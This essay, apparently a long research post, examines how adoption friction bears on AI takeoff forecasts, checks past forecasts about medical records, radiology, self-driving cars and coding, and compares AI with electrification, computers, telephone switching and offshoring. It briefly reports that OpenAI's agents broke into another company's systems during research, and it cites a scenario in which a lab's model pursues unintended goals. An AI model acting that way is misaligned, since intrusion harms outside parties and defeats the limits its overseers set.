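Competition limits how much friction of this kind a laboratory will accept. A statement on pacing AI research, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in his newsletter, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected new rules in September. The AI Futures Project was right that laboratories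 face little regulation, but the behavior of a laboratory's own models can be a reason to slow down. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the leading laboratory slows down after finding evidence that its model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Who pays for the compute

Laboratories also depend on the rest of the economy for money. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI took in about $6.7 billion and lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Investors cover such losses because they expect many more people and firms to pay for AI later. Slow adoption could therefore reduce a laboratory's compute well before the loop produced anything like superintelligence.

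Suppose that a laboratory earns $50 billion a year and spends $100 billion, and that its spending triples every year. If revenue also triples, investors have to provide $450 billion in the second year. If revenue only doubles each year, they have to provide $700 billion. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress continues to require more compute, even minor frictions in deployment will slow both revenue and further growth in compute. Local opposition can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

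However, the customers could be software firms rather than hospitals or banks. Tech Brew attributes Anthropic's boom largely to Claude Code, which programmers use. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year, although most workers still use AI for only a small part of their hours. A takeoff might therefore need patient investors and rapid adoption by software firms, but very little adoption elsewhere.

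Whether that is enough depends on how demand responds to better models, a question Epoch AI raises. Each step in capability may open new markets and start its own S-shaped adoption curve, in which case revenue can keep growing as long as the models improve. Or demand for frontier AI as a whole may level off once the most eager customers have bought it. To keep the loop going, laboratories would then need to win over slower adopters or make research cheaper.

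Takeoff could also depend on adoption through data, because economic activity that uses AI generates data that can improve later models. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI must learn from use. Laboratories can reduce this dependence by building artificial practice environments, which AI may help design, but Cunningham and colleagues say researchers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

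### Friction in quantitative models

Takeoff models leave out different frictions, so their errors appear in different outputs. In Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, long delays in adoption affect the dates at which GDP growth reaches 5 and 20 percent, but not the measure of which tasks AI could readily perform. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI research, where slow diffusion or regulation could keep people in jobs that AI can do.

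Leaving friction out of a model may distort the predicted dates of an economic takeoff more than its length. Suppose a model without friction predicts growth of 5 percent in 2030 and 20 percent in 2034. If adoption delays both dates by three years, the takeoff starts in 2033 but still takes four years. If the delay falls from three years to one as AI improves, the takeoff lasts only two years, from 2033 to 2035. If the easiest industries adopt first and later ones face longer delays, the takeoff lasts more than four years.

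*GATE* accounts for the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly, but one version of it assumes that displaced workers move smoothly to new tasks. If this assumption makes output rise too early in the model, investment in computing also rises too early, and further tasks are then automated too early. Leaving out labour-market friction can therefore distort *GATE*'s forecasts of AI capabilities as well as GDP.

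Since *AI 2027* relies on a few quick adopters, a mistake about how quickly hospitals adopt AI would barely change its dates for new capabilities. But those dates would be too early if compute, human review or security delayed the laboratories by more than the scenario allows, or if money from customers and investors ran short. Its account of political and military events also depends on how quickly officials and soldiers adopt AI.

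Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their 15 percent threshold, partly because they expect it to be slower than the feedback loop inside the laboratory. This makes takeoff look harder, because if higher revenue from better models paid for more compute, takeoff would require a smaller direct contribution to research from each point of capability. The faster AI was adopted, the further the threshold would fall below 15 percent.

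### Effects without customers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, independently of these models, that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to its impact. They also expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that exponential growth is also gradual and can still become extremely fast.

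Anthropic largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about economic effects. It says that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production or how societies organize themselves, and that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A laboratory could own a system that surpasses every scientist while GDP grows at its usual rate.

The argument is weaker for risks. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while they were still in a research environment, so nobody outside OpenAI had to adopt them for the harm to occur. If giving agents a way to reach the internet is already a form of deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, then a laboratory can deploy AI in an afternoon, and the slow process of learning and reorganization that they describe offers no protection.

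Some effects of AI on computer security depend on how quickly many organizations act, and others do not. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, one model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Thousands of organizations may have to repair these, each at its own pace. An attacker with a similar model would not have to wait for those organizations.

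## How forecasts about software and AI have turned out

The main forecasts of AI takeoff concern years that haven't arrived yet, but many forecasts made about software in past decades can already be checked. Software was almost free to copy then too. If that were enough to keep friction from upsetting a forecast, the older forecasts should have turned out well. But the mainframe, for example, lasted years longer than technologists expected.

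### Electronic health records

In 2005 most American medical records were on paper, and only 20 to 25 percent of hospitals had bought an electronic system. Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at the research organization RAND estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* that the country would eventually save more than $81 billion a year if nearly every hospital and doctor used one. About $77 billion of this would come from efficiency, especially shorter hospital stays, and most of the rest from preventing harmful reactions to drugs.

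Hillestad and colleagues scaled up the savings reported by existing users to the whole country. They assumed that adoption would be slow, taking fifteen years to reach 90 percent of providers. They projected annual efficiency savings of $21 billion in the fifth year and $59 billion in the tenth. Their cost estimate even included a 15 percent loss of productivity at doctors' offices during the first three months.

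Another assumption took much of the friction back out of the estimate. Some studies had found that electronic records saved nothing or made matters worse, and Hillestad and colleagues attributed such results to poor or unfinished installation. That is reasonable when estimating what a technology could do, but trouble with installation is a form of friction, and a forecast that leaves out the hospitals that had trouble will predict savings too early.

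They wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen" and that the savings were unlikely without changes to the health care system. They also pointed out that a doctor or hospital that paid for a system typically lost revenue, because the savings went to insurers and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Strictly speaking, the forecast error was made by readers who remembered the $81 billion and forgot the conditions. The study's sponsors had little reason to remind them, since they included Cerner and GE Healthcare, according to Health Imaging, and both companies sold medical software.

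Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also of RAND, revisited the subject in 2013 in *What It Will Take To Achieve The As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, and noted that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion. In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), Kellermann blamed slow adoption and providers who had not changed their procedures. He and Jones also blamed the systems, which were hard to use and could not exchange records.

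The growth in spending is weaker evidence against the forecast than the mixed results on efficiency. On the 2005 model's schedule, savings would have been about $36 billion in the seventh year, less than 5 percent of the $800 billion, so spending could have risen steeply even if every assumption had held.

This is close to a forecast error caused by friction, since some providers did save money with electronic records and many others were slow to adopt them or to reorganize around them. Friction wasn't the only cause, though, because a system that can't read another hospital's files is also a poor product. Free copies would have saved a small practice the price of the software, but the practice would still have had to change how it worked.

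### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, which meant by 2026 at the latest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

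The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent since he spoke, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. By 2025 it had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

AI also doesn't seem to have made the average radiologist much faster. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study in which radiologists read an average of 49.1 examinations a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. The number of radiologists in the study grew by nearly 24 percent in that time, so the added radiologists did most of the extra work. Even so, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the time radiologists took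 to return a result rose by 177 percent between 2014 and 2024. Hospitals therefore had good reason to want a machine that could read scans.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It is free, runs on a single consumer graphics chip and classifies a scan in less than a second. If a low marginal cost were enough for AI to replace workers, it should have happened in radiology.

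Mousa's explanation starts with the tools' limits. Most of them detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the total but cover a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's images. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that flags surgical staples as bleeding.

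General-purpose models such as ChatGPT might remove the need for a separate tool for each question, but they still do worse than qualified radiologists on difficult cases. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested five leading models on 50 such cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), and qualified radiologists beat them all. Two months later, the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's new model got 51 percent right, compared with 45 percent for trainees and 83 percent for qualified radiologists. A revised test has 200 cases and also scores how well the reader's confidence matches the accuracy of the answer. The Decoder reports that human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points on this test and the best of 16 models scored 758.

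These cases are hard by design, so a model could fail them and still read routine X-rays well. But Hinton forecast that AI would be better than radiologists, and hospitals employ specialists largely to handle hard cases. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, he has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis, but his forecast was too early even for that.

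Friction would have delayed the change anyway. As Mousa explains, American regulators let a company sell an assistive tool if it performs as well as tools already on the market, but for a tool that works without a doctor, the company must also prove that the tool will reject any scan it can't handle. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has checked, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

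Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it. By Amdahl's law, software that did all the reading instantly would let such a radiologist handle at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, times as many patients. The figure is old and applies to hospital staff, and a radiologist who reads scans from home all night is much more exposed to automation.

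Demand can grow enough to offset a gain in productivity. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner, and imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. A forecast of job losses can therefore be wrong even when the technology works and hospitals adopt it quickly.

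### Software that spread and did not help

An older technology in the same field had very little friction. In the 1990s developers built programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In trials, doctors were more accurate with the programs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per mammogram for using it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

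The software did not bring the expected benefit. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had started using it. Doctors at those seven performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. Other large studies had similar results, and Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without it found 68 percent.

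Medicare paid to remove the friction, but this technology did not produce the same results in clinics as it had in trials. Its adoption rate alone would have suggested that the forecast had come true.

### Cars that needed only an update

The best test of cheap copying outside medicine may be a forecast by Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to work as driverless taxis in 2020. Tesla had already sold many of the cars, and he expected to turn them into taxis by sending them new software, at a marginal cost close to zero. But the software could not drive safely without a person watching, so Tesla had no driverless system to copy to the cars.

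Ford had more cautiously forecast in 2016 that it would put fully autonomous cars into a commercial ride service in 2021, but it missed that date too. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars, but this was years after the companies' forecast dates and in only a few American cities.

Prospect attributes much of the delay to rare events on the road, such as a box falling off a lorry. A car that handles 99 percent of situations is useless as a taxi, even if it is impressive in a demonstration. The delay from such events is mostly due to missing capability. Friction matters more now that some cars can do the job, because each new city requires vehicles, depots and often a permit.

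### Amodei's forecasts

Forecasts about language models have a shorter record, and much of it comes from people who sell the models. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei what to expect in three years, and Amodei predicted systems that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In 2026 Patel told him that the prediction had been right, but said he was somewhat disappointed because he had assumed such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

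The forecast about capability came true, but the economic effect Patel expected from it did not follow. Friction may have caused some of the gap, but holding a good conversation for an hour also requires much less ability than doing a job for six months.

Amodei made his best-known forecast in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

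In his interview with Patel eleven months later, he said that AI had reached 90 percent "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The original forecast had not named any places, so many listeners must have thought he meant code in general. His suggestion that AI might write essentially all code within a year seems to have been too early even for Anthropic, which later reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure is also a little hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude had already reached 90 percent, although lines written and code merged are different measures.

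Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken him to mean that 90 percent of software engineers would become unnecessary. He sees several stages between the two:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code, and then all of them.
2. AI does 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks.
3. Engineers find new work at a higher level, such as managing the AI.
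4. Demand for engineers falls by 90 percent.

He does expect the last stage. But a forecast about the first stage can come true while the economic effect remains small, as his own estimate of a 15 to 20 percent speed-up suggests. Friction is not needed to explain why programmers still had jobs, because the measure used in the forecast was a poor guide to their employment.

### A plan that was too cautious

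Some forecasts about AI have been too slow. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for 2026 assuming it would grow tenfold in a year. In February, Amodei told Patel he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. In May, he said that revenue and usage had instead grown 80-fold in the first quarter "on an annualized basis" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*).

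The headline misstates the figure. Growth at an annual rate of 80-fold is about threefold growth in one quarter (the fourth root of 80). That agrees with the reported revenue, which rose from an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion. The planned tenfold annual growth would have taken it to about $18 billion after one quarter. Demand was therefore around 1.7 times what the plan allowed for, a large error for three months but much smaller than the eightfold gap between the two annual growth rates.

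Amodei blamed this growth for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute", according to VentureBeat. Customers complained about strict usage limits on Claude Code. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Musk's company had built in Memphis, to get 300 megawatts of additional capacity within a month, even though Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil".

Amodei feared bankruptcy, so he had reason to plan for less growth than he thought likely, and his plan may not show what he expected. But in February he also guessed that growth would slow, and that forecast was too low as well. He thinks growth was faster than expected because the customers were software engineers, who adopt new technology faster than anyone else.

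*AI 2027* also predicted that the US Defense Department would sign contracts with AI companies later than it did. In both cases, buyers could act without much reorganization. A signed contract or a month of heavy use counts as soon as it happens, whereas the RAND savings required hospitals to change how they worked.

### The errors by target

The table sorts these cases by what each forecast was about. An effect here means a result of using the technology, such as money saved, cancers found or jobs lost.

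| Forecast | Target | Error so far | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | Capability | Too fast | Missing capability |
| Amodei, 2023: AI can pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation | Capability | About right | |
| Musk, 2019: a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Capability and use | Too fast | Missing capability |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Use | About right at some firms, by his account | |
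| Anthropic's plan for 2026: tenfold growth | Use | Too slow | Unexpected demand |
| RAND, 2005: $81 billion a year from electronic records | Effect | Too fast, if read as a prediction | Friction, and poor products |
| Trials of mammography software, 1990s: more accurate diagnosis | Effect | No benefit in clinics | Missing capability |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Effect | Wrong direction | Missing capability, rules and rising demand |

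The errors differ depending on what was forecast. All three forecasts of effects were too optimistic about what the technology would do. The forecasts of use were wrong in both directions, and one of the two forecasts of capability alone was about right. We would expect this pattern if a technology has to be used, and other conditions also have to be met, before it has an effect. For example, a hospital has to install electronic records before they can save it money, and even then they may save nothing.

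Friction caused surprisingly few of the famous forecasting failures. Neither Musk's self-driving taxis nor Hinton's scan-reading AI worked by the predicted date, so these failures are not evidence that AI spreads slowly, though some people cite them as proof. RAND's estimate is the only forecast in the table that failed mainly because of friction, and it included a warning.

Friction can also go unnoticed while models are too weak to do the job. If a model had matched the best radiologists in 2021, hospitals would immediately have faced Medicare's payment rule and the insurers' exclusions. Forecasters who blame Hinton's error entirely on weak models may still be wrong about radiologists after correcting their estimate of the models.

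Eight cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, and they are not a representative sample. Obvious failures get more attention than unremarkable successes, and journalists still write about Hinton's remark because it was so plainly wrong. The people who made successful forecasts are the ones who remember them, which also biases the sample. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled expecting in 2019 that language models would earn billions of dollars within five years. They did, but he did not cite a written record of the forecast.

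The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The forecasts that were too fast mostly concern medicine and cars, where mistakes can kill people, and involve older kinds of software. Those that were right or too slow mostly concern language models, whose most eager users are programmers. The difference might be due to generative AI or to programming, and these cases aren't enough to tell which. Uptake by hospitals, banks and others that are slow to adopt new technology would be more informative than further growth in coding tools.

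Several larger forecasts can be checked soon. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would surpass people at virtually every task within two years, according to Prospect's summary. In March 2025 Amodei predicted, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields and able to do any job a person can do remotely. If such models arrive on time but the trillions in revenue he expects soon afterwards take ten years, he will have made the classic error of underestimating friction. A delay in the models themselves would not be evidence about friction either way.

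## Which historical cases AI takeoff most resembles

Forecasts based on how long earlier technologies took to spread depend on which technology is chosen. American factories first used electric motors in 1883, but motors did not supply more than half of the factories' machine power until about 1919. If AI followed that timetable from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would reach the same point in late 2058. The timetable for automatic telephone switching gives about 2040, because dial service reached half of the Bell System roughly 17 years after AT&T installed its first dial telephones. But an inventor had built the switch 30 years before AT&T's first installation. If both technologies are timed from their invention, and AI's invention is taken to be the transformer in 2017, the telephone-based estimate moves to about 2064.

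Fast cases are as easy to find as slow ones. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that farmers quickly took up hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly without much change in medical practice. A forecaster who compares AI to antibiotics will expect takeoff to take years, rather than the decades that a comparison to electricity would suggest.

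A past case is a good guide to AI only if the factors that set its pace are also present in AI. The dispute over friction suggests six features to compare: whether copies are cheap, whether people can use equipment they already own, how much users have to redesign, how many steps are physical or need approval, whether the technology helps to install itself, and whether it helps to improve itself. Choosing the best-known cases instead would yield mostly slow ones, because economists returned to the history of electricity in the 1980s to explain a delay.

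### Electric motors in factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use.

At first, owners replaced only the engine. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single electric motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Later, engineers divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts, an arrangement called unit drive.

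Electricity saved little money directly. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. With the shafts gone, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and light the floor properly. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers were probably enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

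Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' driving power in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Homes also started slowly, with only 3 percent having electric light in 1899, according to David (1990) in *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

Toolmakers caused some of the delay, because they had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive. Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and cheap power from utilities came later. But *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace, however good the new design was.

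The gains were large when they came. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute this only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories.

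Suppliers also learned to do some of the customer's work. In 1905 Detroit Edison, an electric utility, offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. OpenAI's engineers at John Deere are doing similar work.

### Computers and the gains that came late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1989) pointed out that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electricity. He also warned that the analogy had many limitations if taken literally.

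Productivity growth in the United States rose after 1995, about 14 years after the first IBM PC and more than 40 after the first commercial computers. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3 percent a year until about 2004, before slowing again. After those nine years of faster growth, output per hour was about 13 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend.

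Some of that gain came from the industries that made computers and chips, and some from businesses that used them, such as retailers. Feigenbaum and Gross use barcodes to show why a retailer might need so long. Shops began to scan barcodes in the 1970s, and the scanners immediately saved some labour at the checkout. But to get the full benefit, shops also needed inventory software and trained staff, and their suppliers had to change their packaging and labelling.

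Computers are the precedent that counts most against expecting rapid improvement in AI to show up quickly in the economy. Chips improved exponentially throughout decades of disappointing productivity growth, when software was already almost free to copy. Annual productivity growth eventually rose, but by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the acceleration ended within a decade.

### Telephone switching at AT&T

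AT&T, which ran the Bell System, was slow to automate despite its advantages. It was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, had plenty of capital and skilled managers, and made its own equipment. The task it wanted to automate was also narrow. Callers told an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. He offered to sell it to the Bell System, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers thought human operators gave customers a level of attention no machine could match. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings, so the first part of the delay in adopting it happened because the technology was not good enough.

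By 1917 the machines had improved enough that AT&T's engineers recommended them for large cities, where they expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. The first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of the Bell System by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. That year, congressional hearings on unemployment raised the prospect of complete mechanization "in a few years". AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

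The hearings are a clear example of a friction-driven forecast error, although most of the change had happened by 1940. The switches worked, but connecting calls was tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets AT&T used for billing, and helped callers who were lost or in danger. AT&T had to find another way to do each job. It also had to change telephone sets and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

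Even telephone numbers were a problem for dial service. In a large city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and a dial could not transmit a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been feasible without this small invention.

They explain the decades after 1919 differently. With n subscribers, the number of possible connections is

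n(n − 1) / 2

A town with 500 telephone subscribers has about 125,000 possible connections, and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in cities, while a few operators could easily handle a small town. Automatic switching spread to smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. For many years a switch in a small town would have cost more than it saved, so much of the slow last stage of adoption was not due to friction.

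AT&T was a single company and a regulated monopoly, which limits how far its record applies to other companies. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it reasons to invest in equipment. Competition might still have made it automate sooner, since several independent companies installed Strowger's system earlier, especially in rural exchanges where night operators were hard to find.

What happened to the operators is also relevant to forecasts about jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that the switches eliminated most of these jobs. They also find that later generations of young women were just as likely to be employed, because clerical and service jobs grew, but that the operators themselves were more likely to have lower-paid work or none ten years later.

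### Office work sent abroad

A firm would hire a drop-in remote worker, unlike a motor, computer or switch, so the closest precedent is offshoring, in which a company moves work to another country. By the early 2000s, an American firm could send office work over the internet to a programmer in India who cost much less, spoke English and could learn on the job. Offices already had the technology to do this.

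*How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily the work could move abroad. Jobs scored high if they could be done from a distance without losing quality, so data entry scored high and cleaning did not. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two.

Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move offshore. But in slides for a talk that November, he said he expected offshoring to become "a very large phenomenon" eventually, and he warned elsewhere that tens of millions of workers would feel insecure in their jobs. The public argument was about job losses. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* objected that although the United States had lost 68,000 programming jobs between 2002 and 2005, it had gained 210,570 jobs in four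 other computer occupations that were supposedly just as exposed to offshoring.

Twelve years after Blinder's estimate, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, checked it against census data on 414 occupations. Jobs with a high offshoring score had grown no more slowly than jobs with a low one, but many more of the people in them now worked from home. Employers had used the technology to let Americans work remotely at least as often as to replace them.

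Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a freelance hiring site that had an interest in good news about remote work. The comparison also cannot show how fast the exposed occupations would have grown if no work had gone abroad. India built a large industry exporting software and office services, and American programming might have grown faster without it. But a column on VoxEU, where economists summarize their research, reports a similar result from another measure. About 25 percent of American jobs could in principle have been moved abroad, and holding such a job had little detectable effect on a worker's wages or chance of being laid off.

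Offshoring is relevant to Patel's view that firms make little use of AI because the models can't learn on the job. Indian programmers could learn on the job, and they were cheap and available, but this was evidently not enough for firms to replace most of the Americans whose work could in principle have moved.

A lower price alone won't make AI different from offshoring. Suppose an American programmer costs $60 an hour, an Indian one $20, and an AI agent $12. The Indian programmer saves the firm $40 an hour and the agent saves it $48. Even a free agent would save only $60, 50% more than offshoring. If a firm found $40 an hour too little to justify handing over the work, it might not hand the work to an agent even at zero marginal cost.

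AI has other advantages over offshoring. A firm that wants a thousand more Indian engineers has to find and train them, and wages rise as its competitors do the same, whereas it could copy an AI worker if the compute were available. AI also works at any hour and doesn't resign. But a foreign supplier signs a contract and can compensate the customer for its mistakes, and its staff get to know the customer over the years. Offshoring therefore doesn't set a firm limit on how fast AI labour could spread, but it is a good reason to expect firms to give AI fewer jobs than it could do.

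### Arrival and depth over two centuries

Technologies may spread faster than they used to, in which case all four examples would lead us to underestimate how fast AI will spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, on average, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo covered 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found that the average delay fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

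Some of that fall may occur because the slowest cases are not yet in the data, since a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have taken 50 years to arrive anywhere. Even so, the trend is old and large enough to be real.

Use has not caught up in the same way. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) distinguished when a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival, but the gap in use widened. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones did. Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In their model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of that increase.

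Comin, Hobijn and Rovito seem to disagree in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. They find that countries' adoption levels for a given technology converge by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. Both results can hold if latecomers catch up part of the way and then settle at a lower level. Fink and colleagues estimate that use in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, and they see the first signs that the gap is closing for technologies from after 2000. Those signs are recent, and digital services may be easier to use intensively than tractors or electricity.

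Most of the 36 years that electric motors needed passed in a country that already had them, while its factory owners decided whether to rebuild. Data on arrival don't measure that kind of delay, so the 70 percent fall in the delay in arrival doesn't justify cutting the 36 years to 11, which would bring AI's halfway point forward from 2058 to 2033. Data on intensity come closer to measuring it, and they show a much smaller improvement.

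### The cases and AI, feature by feature

| Feature | Electric motors | Computers | Telephone switching | Offshoring | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies | No | Software only | No | No, since firms must hire each worker | Yes, but each copy needs compute to run |
| Equipment already in place | Old shafts at first, then none | Little until the 1990s | Lines, but not switches or dials | Nearly all | Yes for users, no for data centres |
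| Redesign by users | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Moderate | Light for individuals, heavy for firms |
| Physical or regulated steps | Many | Some | Many | Few | Few in office work, many elsewhere |
| Helps install itself | No | A little | No | Somewhat, through suppliers' staff | Yes, for the technical part |
| Helps improve itself | Barely | Yes, weakly | No | No | Yes, but how strongly is unknown |
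| Outcome | Half of factory power after 36 years | Faster productivity growth 14 years after the PC | Half the network 17 years after the first dial telephones | No visible job losses after about a decade | 45 percent of US workers after three and a half years |

The entries in the bottom row measure different things. The 45 percent for AI includes anyone who uses it for work. Electrification would also look much faster if we counted every factory with at least one electric motor.

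No past case matches AI in every row of the table. Offshoring is the closest match on equipment, computers are the closest on the low cost of copying, and all the machines resemble AI in how much they require of an established organization. Comparing each past case with one part of AI makes more sense than looking for a single precedent.

Hybrid corn, which is not in the table, is the best match for consumer chatbots. Farmers could plant it in the same fields with the same machinery, just as people can open a chatbot on a phone they already have. The comparison correctly predicts rapid adoption, but it would mislead a forecaster about the benefits, because better seed raises the yield of the whole field, whereas a chatbot helps only with the questions people bring to it.

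AI in established firms looks more like the electric motor. Most firms are still like the mill that installed a motor but kept its shafts. They use AI to write the same emails and summaries faster, and jobs have hardly changed. If the comparison holds, the larger gains will come when firms reorganize the work, and new firms will do this first. The reorganization should take less than 36 years, though. A factory building lasts for decades, but a firm can rewrite a procedure in a week once people agree on it, and AI can now do much of the programming that slowed the move to client/server computing.

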